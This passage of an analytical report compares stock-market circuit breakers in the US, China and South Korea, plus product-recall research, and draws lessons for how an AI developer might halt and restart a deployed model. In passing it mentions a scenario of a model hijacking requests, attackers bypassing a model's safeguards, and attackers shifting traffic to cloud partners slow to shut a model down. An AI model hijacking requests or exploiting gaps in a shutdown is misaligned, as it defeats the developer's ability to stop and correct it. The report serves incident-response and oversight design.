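This automatic rule depends on an accurate index, and on 9 March 2020 the index was several minutes behind the market. The official S&P 500 uses the last sale price of each share, and counts a share that hasn't yet traded that day at the previous day's price. Connault found that three seconds after the opening, all 135 of the index's Nasdaq-listed companies had traded, but only 200 of the 369 listed on the New York Stock Exchange, where opening is partly manual. A fund that tracks the index had been down more than 7% since about 9:10. Connault calculated that up-to-date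 prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01. The actual halt began at 9:34:13.

A developer's trigger can lag in the same way. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues in which a model hijacks requests, the automatic limit counted only bad answers that users had noticed and reported.

### How trading resumes

The listing exchange accepts, changes and cancels orders throughout the halt but doesn't match buyers with sellers, so the waiting orders can overlap. Just before one large fund reopened on 9 March 2020, the highest bid was $205 and the lowest offer was $187, orders that would have matched instantly in normal trading. The exchange clears overlapping orders with an auction, which finds one price for all the orders that can trade. For this fund, about 25,000 shares to buy and 25,000 to sell overlapped around $193. Other exchanges generally wait for the listing exchange to reopen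 a share before they trade it again.

Some exchanges set a collar, a limit on how far the reopening price may move, and extend the auction if the price would fall outside it. The MWCB Working Group reported that in March 2020, funds that reopened under such a collar were less likely to be paused again within half an hour. The comparison is rough because different exchanges list different funds, but Nasdaq has since adopted similar collars.

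The rules for triggers, length and reopening are set before any crash. The auctions start after 15 minutes, and each share resumes trading when its own auction is complete. Nobody has to show that the cause of the fall has gone away. That is reasonable for a market, where the lower price may be the right one. But a bypass of an AI model's safeguards that worked before a 15-minute halt will still work afterward unless someone has fixed it. An AI developer could copy the timetable and the staged return, but it would also need to test the repair.

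There is little evidence that 15 minutes is the right length. When the exchanges shortened the halts in 1996, they said better technology let them handle a rush of orders faster. Connault pointed out that computers do not need 15 minutes to run an auction, so the time must be for people. During the halt on 9 March 2020, he saw large batches of orders cancelled at once while nothing else was happening in the market, and people may have stepped in to cancel them. He could not tell from his data whether they had needed the full 15 minutes.

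### Four halts in March 2020

The redesigned breaker went off for the first time as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and then three more times in the next nine days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

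*Falls in the S&P 500 from the previous close, as reported by the MWCB Working Group.*

The SEC asked the exchanges to study these events. The exchanges formed the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group with the brokerage industry's own regulator and advisers from six financial firms, including BlackRock and Citadel Securities. The exchanges were therefore judging a mechanism they run, though they had better data than anyone else.

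The group looked at how easily people could trade and how much prices moved. Its measures included the size of the auctions, the number of shares on offer at the best price, the second-to-second movement of quoted prices, and how often trading in individual shares paused again after reopening. It compared the four halt days with the calm month of January 2020 and with the other days in the turbulent period from 24 February to 1 May.

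Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Reopening was fastest on 18 March, when all the shares had already been trading for hours and firms had been through three earlier halts. The reopening auctions were smaller than normal opening auctions, but on the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as an ordinary opening auction in January. The group took this as a sign that the halts had not driven traders away. Prices moved more than usual on all four days but settled soon after trading resumed.

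It is less clear how far markets settled after the halts. In its detailed analysis, the group found that volatility after the halts was about the same as in the surrounding turbulent weeks, and that only exchange-traded funds came close to January's calm. In its conclusions, however, it said that volatility in general had returned to levels similar to January's. That broader claim fits the analysis less well. The group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed trading, as intended, and had done no damage.

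Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, and some of the industry experts at first doubted that it made sense to stop trading so early. The experts considered having the circuit breaker take effect only at 9:45, or using a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes. They rejected both options because the start of the day is often the most volatile part and traders had by then got used to the existing rule.

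### Did the halts calm the market?

Outside researchers were a little less positive. In *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, Li and Yao (2023) used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. They found that volatility and the spread both rose immediately after the market reopened. The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and is a cost to traders. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Greenwald and Stein's theory had predicted this return of buyers. Li and Yao concluded that the halts made conditions worse at first but then helped to stabilise the market.

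The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade body, reached a more favourable view. Its *Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022) compared trading before and after each halt, and found that selling pressure eased and prices reflected information better afterwards. Traders held back from aggressive orders just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect would produce. However, the federation's press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reports that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share.

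The federation studied companies just inside and just outside the S&P 500, but neither group can serve as a control because the halts stopped trading in both. All research on these halts has this problem, because every American share stopped trading at once. Any comparison has to use other days or other countries, where conditions were different. A simple before-and-after comparison is also biased in favour of the halt, because the breaker trips only at extreme moments, and these tend to be followed by calmer ones anyway. In 2010, for example, the Dow recovered from a 9% fall within minutes without a market-wide halt.

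The MWCB Working Group's comparison periods also cannot isolate the effect of the halts. That would require days on which the market fell 7% and kept trading, which the rule prevents except near the close. The nearest case was 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% without triggering a halt. The four halts also shared a cause and came within eight trading days, while the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, was cutting interest rates and announcing emergency lending. They are therefore closer to one episode than to four independent tests.

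The group also rejected the magnet effect on thin evidence. It argued that the index had kept falling after each halt and then stopped short of 13%, so neither trigger seemed to be pulling prices towards it. But the magnet effect concerns the minutes before a trigger, and on 16 March trading lasted one second before the halt. Kodres examined the same four days and thought that falls had accelerated towards the threshold and that the effect was present.

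The March halts are much stronger evidence that a market can stop and restart in an orderly way than that a halt calms prices, because the stop and restart can be observed directly. The evidence on stopping and restarting may also be more useful to an AI developer, who has no prices to calm but has to stop a model everywhere and later restart it.

### Late stops and rehearsals

Some trading continued after the halts began. The main futures exchange, CME, did not receive the data feed that carries the halt message. Its staff waited to hear of each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand, about one minute after each trigger. About 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays, and CME let all of them stand. Options exchanges, which trade rights to buy or sell shares at a set price, received the message, but about 5,000 options trades were still made after the halts had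 begun. The exchanges cancelled them.

The futures market had its own, tighter limit at night, which stopped prices from falling more than 5%. A fund tracking the same index had no such limit and kept falling. The trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* reports that each time the futures limit was lifted, the futures moved to the price the fund already implied. The limit hid the fall without preventing it, and it deprived some investors of their usual way to protect themselves.

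CME changed its rules in October 2020. The overnight limit is now 7%, the same as the stock market's first trigger. After a 15-minute halt, futures reopen five minutes before shares, so that traders have a guide to prices when the auctions begin.

An AI model sold through several cloud companies could stop just as unevenly. If one partner waits for a phone call while the others act on an automatic signal, attackers have a minute or more to move their requests to the partner still running it. The developer should also decide beforehand what happens to work the model completes after the official halt time.

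The exchanges find many such faults through industry-wide tests, which they run four times a year. Firms practise receiving the halt and restart messages and can take part in mock reopening auctions. Each exchange must join at least two tests a year. FinanceFeeds' *SEC approves NYSE proposal to require certain members to take part* describes the New York Stock Exchange rule that has required some member firms to join one test a year since 2018. The MWCB Working Group wanted every exchange to adopt the same requirement. It also wanted firms to confirm that they could process the messages and send orders after a halt, or had at least tried to.

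In 2019 the exchanges prepared to rehearse the morning after a 20% fall, which has never happened under the current rule. They found two problems that had gone unnoticed in plans nobody had used. The exchanges had different plans for reopening, and a central system would have rejected official closing prices sent during the halt. They fixed both problems in March 2020. Firms had been practising for years by then, and Connault thought it remarkable how many trading programs coped with an event that had last occurred in 1997.

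### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

South Korea's exchange stops its main market for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the country's leading share index, has been down at least 8% for one minute. The one-minute condition, which the American rule lacks, filters out falls that reverse at once. The exchange halted the market on 5 August 2024 and did not do so again until 4 March 2026. Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026) reports that the year's total had reached seven by mid-July, more than in the previous 26 years combined. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the year's tenth halt came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened.

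After these halts, prices sometimes kept falling and sometimes partly recovered. On 4 March the index went on to fall 12% in all (MoneyWeek, *Stock market circuit breaker*, 2026). On 9 March it recovered part of its loss and was down 6.5% by mid-afternoon (Financial News, *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker*, 2026). On 23 June the fall deepened to nearly 10% after trading resumed (DSIJ, *KOSPI Trading Halted for 20 Minutes*), but on 26 June the loss shrank to a little over 5% (Park, *KOSPI Plummets Over 5%, Falls Below 8,400 Mark*, 2026).

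Korean investors used to expect the KOSPI to rebound on the trading day after a halt, and it rose after nine of the first 12. That pattern weakened in July 2026, when the index lost 4.9% on the day of one halt and another 5.4% the day after. These moves don't show what effect the halts had, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them.

Analysts quoted by Financial News blamed the frequent halts partly on leveraged funds, which magnify the daily moves of a single share. Five of the year's first seven halts came after funds tied to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, two chipmakers that dominate the index, began trading in late May. The Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026) tightened the rules for such funds and required new investors to complete a practice session first. The market did not halt again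 until November, though the new rules may not be the reason.

The 8% trigger had stayed the same while the market became much more volatile. A percentage trigger keeps up with a rising index, which avoids the fault American exchanges discovered in 1997, but it doesn't account for how much prices normally move. Hui Chen advises setting wider triggers in volatile markets because a tight one stops normal trading after fairly modest news, MIT Sloan reported. A developer faces the same problem if its ordinary rate of alarms rises, for example because a new classifier flags more harmless requests.

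South Korea also has a milder measure, the sidecar, which suspends only automated program orders for five minutes when index futures move by 5% and stay there for a minute. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counted 43 sidecars on the main market by 30 July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after a sidecar, and a full halt followed. Critics told Lee that orders build up during the five minutes and arrive together afterwards, while a defender of the system saw the falls as an overdue correction that no pause could have prevented.

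The United States abandoned its own sidecar in 1999, after the SEC found that halts could make it harder for trading to establish the right price. Hong Kong uses a different partial measure for individual shares of large companies. When a share's price moves too far within five minutes, it can trade only within a fixed price range for the next five.

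## Trading halts that misfired, and automatic against discretionary halts

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. American price limits on individual shares and funds have also misfired. In August 2015 they paused trading in hundreds of funds in one morning, and in 2023 and 2024 faults in the market's own systems triggered them. Economists still dispute how much the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before an expected halt, adds to such failures, and whether officials would time a halt better than a fixed trigger does.

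### China's four-day circuit breaker

The Chinese rule was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index moved 5% in either direction, trading in shares and index futures stopped for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. Regulators drew up the rule after the index fell 45% between June and August 2015. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the times at which the rule halted trading.

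| Date | 5% trigger | Trading resumed | 7% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2016 | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
| 7 January 2016 | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

*The times of resumption follow from the 15-minute length of the first halt.*

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index took more than two hours of trading to fall 5% and another six minutes to reach 7%. On 7 January it took 12 minutes of trading to fall 5% and about one more to reach 7%, so investors could trade for roughly 13 minutes instead of the usual four hours.

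China's two triggers were two percentage points apart, while the first two American triggers are six points apart. After the 15-minute halt, traders knew that a further small fall would keep them from trading until the next day. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) thought the triggers were too low and too close together. American exchanges had drawn a similar lesson from their 1997 halts.

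Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* reported that the Chinese regulator defended the breaker after the first day's halts, arguing that the market needed time to adapt. Close to midnight on 7 January, the regulator suspended the breaker. By then, share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of Finland's central bank. The regulator's spokesman told reporters that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good.

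Shanghai's main index rose 1.97% the next day, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, but one day's rise is weak evidence that the breaker caused the fall. With or without a circuit breaker, investors also had reason to sell that week, before large shareholders could. A six-month ban on sales by shareholders who owned more than 5% of a company was due to expire on 8 January, as Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) explains, and some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares.

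Jian and colleagues tried to isolate the breaker's effect by studying index futures second by second. They looked for price jumps, sudden moves too large to be ordinary fluctuation. In the ten trading days before the rule took effect, they found 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes (0.48%). Under the rule, they found 10 jumps in 624 minutes (1.6%), and the average jump was more than twice as large.

Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the lower trigger. Each percentage point closer raised the probability of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points, a large increase relative to the average of 1.6%. The economists found no such pattern in an earlier period when the index moved just as far without a breaker in force. Near the trigger, demand for immediate trades rose, but the shares and bids on offer did not increase to meet it.

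Two other measures showed nothing unusual. Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly as prices neared the trigger, and prices remained about as likely to go up as down in the next minute. Most earlier research on the magnet effect relied on measures like these, so a more conventional study of the same four days would have found no magnet effect.

The finding about jumps is based on ten jumps in one week, and it held for two of the three futures contracts that Jian and colleagues tested. They also excluded everything that happened after the first halt on each day, including the rush from 5% to 7%, the part of the episode that critics most often blame on the magnet effect.

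Two other studies support the critics. Individual Chinese shares also have daily price limits, and a few were rising towards their upper limits while the rest of the market collapsed. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found that the pull of these upper limits grew six-fold once the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger. Buyers, as well as sellers, seem to have been hurrying to trade. But the six-fold figure comes from one of several measures and a small group of shares. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts added to volatility and speculation and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with what investors know.

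An AI developer that plans a short halt followed by an indefinite one could repeat the Chinese mistake. If the second trigger is close to the first, customers and attackers will see the short halt as a warning of the indefinite one and use the model as heavily as they can between the two.

### How 1,278 pauses happened in one morning

Since 2013 the American Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) rules have banned trades in each share outside a set price band. The middle of the band is a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. Under the current rule, which the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out, trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its best quote reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds.

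The 15-second wait prevents many false alarms. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a study by two SEC economists, found that prices usually moved back from the edge of the allowed price band within that time. When trading did pause, prices tended to return afterwards to the band that had applied before the pause. This suggests many pauses came from a brief shortage of buyers or sellers rather than from news about the company. A disproportionate number happened in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, when the reference price is least reliable.

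On 24 August 2015 share prices fell sharply at the opening, and the rules paused trading 1,278 times. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most such products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade on an exchange. The fund's price normally stays close to the basket's value because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

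That morning, separate safeguards against a crash delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the shares that the funds held. Without those prices, the professionals could not tell what the baskets were worth, and many stopped trading the funds, according to an analysis published by Hedge Fund Alpha. Fund prices then dropped through their bands, which set off the pauses. The rules were meant for trouble in a single share, such as a mistyped order, and few people had expected them to stop hundreds of securities at once, according to the same analysis.

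Late openings cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, although its shares are listed on a different exchange. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared funds that paused with similar ones that did not. They found that pauses came after trading surged and those who normally stand ready to trade pulled back. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 and funds whose shares rarely traded were more likely to pause.

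One safeguard had therefore helped to set off another. The delayed openings may have been sensible for each share, but they removed the prices that kept the funds stable. An AI company can create the same problem if it blocks one model and many users switch to a second, where the sudden rise in traffic sets off alarms.

### When the trigger works and the data are wrong

The first price band of the day normally depends on the opening auction, which the listing exchange runs at 9:30. On 24 January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold that auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 securities. The SEC (2026) traced the failure to a maintenance job the night before.

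Staff had switched on the backup trading system to repair some hardware. When they finished, they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. An automated check at about 11 p.m. failed, partly because the backup was still on. Staff assumed the unfinished repair explained the failure and marked the check as successful without investigating further or asking a supervisor.

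Overnight, the backup published zero-price quotes for the 2,824 securities. The main system treated any published quote as proof that a security had already had its opening auction. At 1:48 a.m. staff noticed that both systems were running, so they shut down the backup and restarted the main system. But the restart reloaded the false records from another database. By 3:33 a.m. staff believed they had solved the problem.

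At 9:30 the main system skipped the auctions and began ordinary trading. It also cancelled the orders that customers had placed only for the auctions. The first trades matched the remaining orders, sometimes at prices far from those on other exchanges, and these first prices became the reference prices. In 84 securities the resulting price bands were so far from the real market that a pause was certain.

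Staff then looked into the pauses and confirmed that quotes had stayed at the edge of the bands long enough to require them, but did not check whether the bands themselves were right. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all systems were working normally. Staff discovered the missing auctions at about 10:09, and at 10:53 they still did not know how many securities had missed one.

The exchange said in a statement published by Markets Media (2023) that 4,341 trades in 251 securities would be cancelled. It paid its members more than $5.77 million for their losses and later paid a $9 million penalty. It has since added a check that each auction took place, and a second person must now approve any override of a failed check. The main system also keeps its own record of auctions instead of relying on quotes that come back from outside.

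A different fault distorted the bands on 3 June 2024, after the Consolidated Tape Association, which combines prices from several exchanges into one public feed, installed new software. *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024) reported that the fault led to mistaken halts in about 40 shares. The exchange paused more than 70 that day, according to American Banker's *Bank stocks among those that plunged 99% due to NYSE glitch*, so some of the pauses may have been genuine.

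Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive class of share had closed at $627,400 the previous Friday, but about a dozen trades now went through at $185.10. The association said in a statement, quoted in Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* (2024), that it ended the fault by switching to a second data centre that still ran the old software. This was like returning an AI model to an earlier version, and it kept the rest of the market open.

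The halt in Berkshire lasted longer than the software fault, and the reopening caused new losses. The share reopened shortly before 11:36 a.m. at $648,000 and rose to $741,971 within 98 seconds, according to the broker Interactive Brokers. Customers who had placed market orders during the halt bought as the price rose, some of them at the peak. The share closed at $631,110.

The exchange cancelled the trades at $185.10 but not the ones near $740,000. In a letter to the SEC, Interactive Brokers (2024) wrote that the exchanges said they had no authority to review trades inside the published price bands. The broker has an interest in the dispute because its customers were among the buyers. But the rule still has a weakness, because the bands follow recent prices and so, in a fast rise, move up with the mistaken prices they should catch.

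In both cases, the automatic rule misfired because the reference price was wrong. An AI developer's trigger can misfire in a similar way when a stricter classifier flags a larger share of requests. Engineers who confirm only that the share passed the trigger level will repeat the New York staff's error. They also need a measure that doesn't come from the classifier, such as having people read a sample of the flagged requests.

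### Does an approaching halt speed up trading?

European exchanges interrupt trading in single shares far more often than any country stops its whole market, so they provide a much larger sample than China's four days. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) studied 3,271 short interruptions on two large European trading venues and found the opposite of a magnet effect. As prices neared the trigger, traders placed less aggressive orders and traded less, and prices moved less. Falling prices began to recover before the interruption.

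In London, by contrast, Brugler and Linton's *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) found that volatility rose as a share neared its limit. The paper examined halts in single shares during July and August 2011. Its finding fits the magnet effect, but, as with the American futures data, the volatility may simply have moved the price towards the limit.

| Study | Setting | What the trigger stops | Near the trigger |
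|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | Chinese index futures, January 2016 | The whole market, for 15 minutes and then the day | More price jumps, but no change in ordinary volatility |
| Wong and colleagues | Chinese shares near their price ceilings, January 2016 | The whole market, as above | Stronger pull towards the ceilings |
| Brugler and Linton | London, July and August 2011 | One share, until an auction | Higher volatility |
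| Clapham | Two European venues | One share, briefly | Slower trading and lower volatility |

The length of the halt could explain much of this disagreement. An investor who failed to sell before China's second trigger on 7 January lost almost a full day of trading, while a European investor usually waits minutes. Chen and colleagues' model also predicts a weaker effect when less of the day remains.

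Traders also differ between markets. Wang and colleagues note that individual investors dominate in China, and these investors may panic more quickly than professionals. Clapham's result held whether high-speed computer trading was heavy or light, so such trading is less likely to be the only explanation for the calm in Europe. Comparing countries can't separate the effect of the investors from the effect of the rule.

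Keeping halt triggers secret seems to matter less than theory suggests. China's triggers were public, and investors rushed to sell because they could see the halt coming, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a working paper from the EU's markets regulator. But Clapham found no magnet effect with either published or secret limits. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against disclosure, and warned that people may hold back from trading if they do not know how long a halt will last.

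Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found inconsistent results. Many early studies used daily prices, which cannot reveal a rush to trade that lasts a few minutes. Most covered single shares, because market-wide halts were rare. Many also concerned price limits, under which trading continues within a set range, so investors have less reason to hurry than when the market is about to close.

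These studies make a magnet effect plausible for long halts of a whole market but doubtful for short interruptions of one share. An AI model withdrawn after a security failure may stay offline for days, so if attackers can anticipate the trigger, the Chinese case is the closer comparison, even though its evidence is more limited.

Guillaumie and colleagues also studied trading on other markets during a halt, using data on 10,000 shares and other securities traded in the EU between April and December 2016. In Subrahmanyam's theory, traders move from the halted market to a smaller satellite market. In the European data, trading on the satellite market almost stopped too, because investors were waiting for the main market to set a new price. Users of a halted AI model have no such reason to wait before they switch to a rival.

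The working paper found lower volatility after the halts and no harm to price discovery, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened. The volatility result has the same weakness as the before-and-after comparisons of March 2020.

### Halts that officials call

As Subrahmanyam argued, officials can act on facts that no price trigger can detect. European supervisors, for example, may suspend trading in a share if they suspect insider trading or manipulation, or if the company has published inaccurate information. An exchange may also stop trading when its own computers fail.

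It is hard to measure whether such halts help. In a 1994 study that Brugler and Linton summarise, Lee, Ready and Seguin examined discretionary halts on the New York Stock Exchange. They compared trading after each halt with normal trading in the same share at that time of day, and with cases where prices had moved as far without a halt. Volume and volatility were significantly higher after the halts.

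The officials' halts may look harmful because officials often step in when they know that important news is coming. That news would have caused heavy trading and large price moves even without a halt. Matching on past price moves removes only part of this selection problem, since the officials knew something that prices did not yet reflect. A developer that halts its model only in the gravest incidents will have the same problem, because its halts will be associated with the worst outcomes.

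Corwin and Lipson later studied New York trading halts called for news and those called for an imbalance between buy and sell orders. The distinction is useful because news changes what a share is worth, while an imbalance may pass once more traders arrive.

Automatic halts are easier to evaluate than discretionary ones, because researchers know what triggered them and can look for near misses. Brugler and Linton compared occasions when a large London share hit the limit that triggers a halt with occasions when one nearly did. In falling markets, a halt in one share improved trading in other shares from the same industry. In rising markets, it made trading in other shares noisier, both inside and outside the industry.

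The study also used a natural experiment created by the London rules. After a halt, the exchange ends the auction at a random moment within a 30-second window, so some halts last slightly longer by chance. Longer auctions made later prices less efficient when the share had been falling, but made no clear difference when it had been rising. Selection cannot explain the result, because the length was random. The test provides little evidence about whether to halt at all, because every share in it had already been halted.

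Spain's main stock market uses both automatic price limits and suspensions at officials' discretion, so comparing them there avoids differences between countries. The selection problem remains, because the shares in the two groups were in different situations from the start. A price limit takes effect after a large move, while an official may suspend a share before it has moved at all.

The misfires don't clearly favour either automatic or discretionary halts. In China, the rule closed the market twice without anyone having to judge whether closing it would help, but the officials who might have made that judgement were still defending the rule after the first closure. In New York in 2023, people missed several chances to notice the fault. They were relying on the same false records as the machines, and their judgement added little until someone looked at the auctions directly.

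An AI developer can make its halts easier to judge later by also recording near misses to compare them with. These include warnings that almost reached the trigger and incidents in which a manager considered a halt and decided against it.

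## Statistical studies of when companies recall products and what recalls achieve

Before recalling a product, a company has to decide that it is defective, whereas a stock exchange halts trading when an index crosses a set threshold. The company usually has to decide on incomplete evidence, with money at stake and some freedom to wait. Researchers have studied thousands of American recalls and learned more about when companies act and what recalls cost them than about how much harm recalls prevent.

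### How American recalls work

The US government defines a recall as any step a company or public agency takes to protect people from goods that could injure them or make them ill (quoted in Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024). A recall can therefore mean repairing a part, destroying one bad batch or withdrawing a product permanently. Most recalls are partial measures, and only permanent withdrawal is close to halting an AI model everywhere.

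The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees recalls of drugs and medical devices and sorts them into three classes by danger. Class I covers defects that may seriously harm or kill people, Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, and Class III covers defects unlikely to hurt anyone (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*). The agency issues guidelines but relies on companies to start device recalls, according to the University of Illinois. Companies issue nearly all recalls of medical products voluntarily, according to the management researcher George Ball in *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, published in The Conversation.

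The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order carmakers to recall and repair unsafe cars. Carmakers must report a safety defect within five working days, but the count starts only when the carmaker itself decides that the defect exists.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires companies to report a toy or other household product within 24 hours of obtaining information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that it is dangerous or breaks a safety rule. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found that every toy recall they examined was officially voluntary. An official told them that a compulsory recall would have to go through the legal system, and could not think of one among the past year's toy recalls. The recalls are only loosely voluntary, though, because the agency investigates complaints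 and, once it has confirmed them, writes to the company to start a recall.

The deadline for carmakers doesn't begin until the company reaches a conclusion, and there is no time limit on the investigation before that. Under the commission's stricter rules, a company's investigation should take no more than ten working days unless the company can show that a longer one is reasonable. The commission's Fast Track programme gives companies another reason to act quickly. If a company stops sales and begins a recall within 20 working days of its report, the commission's staff make no preliminary finding that the product is hazardous.

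The FDA formally terminates a recall when it judges that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product. Before that, the company carries out effectiveness checks, in which it contacts the shops or hospitals it supplied to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. Termination does not establish that a withdrawn product is safe to sell again.

### How long companies take

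The largest study of toy recalls, Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011), covers 528 recalls by 216 companies between 1993 and 2008. *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, in strategy+business, summarises its findings. In 62% of cases, the company recalled the toy before anyone had reported an injury or damage. These preventive recalls came about 750 days after the toy's first sale, roughly 150 days later than recalls that followed an injury. Hora and colleagues suspected that companies were delaying to protect their share price, since investors often treat a preventive recall as an admission of guilt.

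The comparison can't establish that, because it measures time from the first sale, not from when someone at the company first suspected a problem. A toy that fails a routine test in its third year counts as a slow recall even if the company acts the same day, while an injury may expose a flaw within weeks of launch. Some or all of the 150 days could therefore reflect how defects are discovered.

Recalls for design flaws, 76% of the total, took about 130 days longer than recalls for manufacturing faults such as lead paint. This may be because a company can often trace a manufacturing fault to one supplier but has to blame itself for a design flaw. Retailers and distributors recalled toys faster than toy companies did, perhaps because they are closer to customers. AI developers may have the same disadvantage as toy companies, since the businesses that build on their models often see bad answers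 first.

Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025), in *Recall Campaign Timing*, measured two intervals that start later. The first is the time since a competitor recalled a similar car. The second runs from a carmaker's defect notice to the regulator until the day owners hear that a repair is ready. The second interval matters for safety because the company has already admitted the defect and the cars are still on the road.

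A 2017 study of car recalls by Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues found that companies took longer to issue a recall when the defect was more severe, according to *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls* (Vath, 2017). The researchers had expected companies to act faster on severe defects. More reputable brands issued recalls sooner, and share prices fell further when a company had waited longer.

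Jayachandran offered two explanations for the delay. One is that nobody wants to admit to a serious problem, so people inside the company communicate badly about it. The other is that serious problems take longer to investigate, because the company has to find the cause and make sure it is gone. A longer delay could therefore reflect bad management or good engineering. The penalty for waiting is also hard to isolate, because the slowest recalls tended to involve the worst defects, which would have alarmed investors anyway.

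Whichever explanation is right, the finding counts against investigating fully before restricting a service. The most harmful failures are likely to need the longest investigations, so waiting for the result does the most harm in those cases. In the worked example on pausing to investigate, restricting service first and finding the cause afterwards led to the smallest loss.

Delaying a recall can also be more profitable. *Before It's Too Late* models a manufacturer that decides how hard to investigate a defect and when to recall in order to maximize profit. The manufacturer has more reason to delay if it notices the defect early and if media coverage would hurt sales badly. Early discovery presumably matters because most sales are still to come. Data from the car industry supported the model's predictions.

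### What managers do with their discretion

Historical records rarely show what a manager knew when deciding on a recall, but an experiment can control what participants know. In *The decision to recall*, Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018) asked 167 managers at a large medical device company how likely they were to recall a device, varying the facts of the case. They then repeated the experiment with 614 people recruited online.

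Participants were less likely to recall a device if a physician could spot the defect before using it, and more likely to if they understood the defect's root cause. In a further test with 372 people online, Ball and colleagues examined the reasoning behind these choices. When physicians could detect the defect, participants expected less harm to patients and also judged the recall's cost differently, but the expected harm had more influence on their decisions. Understanding the root cause affected decisions by changing how costly participants thought the recall would be.

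It is sensible that the managers were less willing to recall a device when the defect was visible, because a visible defect is less dangerous than a hidden one. Their reluctance when the root cause was unknown is more troubling. A device that fails for unknown reasons can hurt just as many patients, and the maker is less able to say which units are safe. After a security failure, an AI developer usually doesn't know at first how the attackers got in, so managers with the same habit would hesitate most in the first hours. However, the decisions were hypothetical and didn't affect the managers' careers, and all of the managers worked for one company.

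In *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) studied real decisions by drug companies. They compared the number of competing versions of each drug with recalls for manufacturing faults. Their sample had 939 recalls by 64 companies between 2002 and 2014, according to the Mendoza College of Business, where Wowak taught.

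Drugs with more competition had more recalls overall, but the increase came from severe recalls, in which managers have little choice. Mild recalls, which leave managers much more discretion, became less common. Ball and colleagues suggested that price pressure leads companies to relax quality standards, but if competition only lowered quality, both kinds of recall should have increased. The most likely explanation for the split is that companies under pressure skip recalls when they have a choice.

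That is still an inference. Settling the question would take a count of the mild defects that companies found and ignored, which the study does not have. Drugs that face heavy competition are also often older generics, which may differ from other drugs in how they are made and how often inspectors visit the factory. Competition might also change the kinds of fault that occur.

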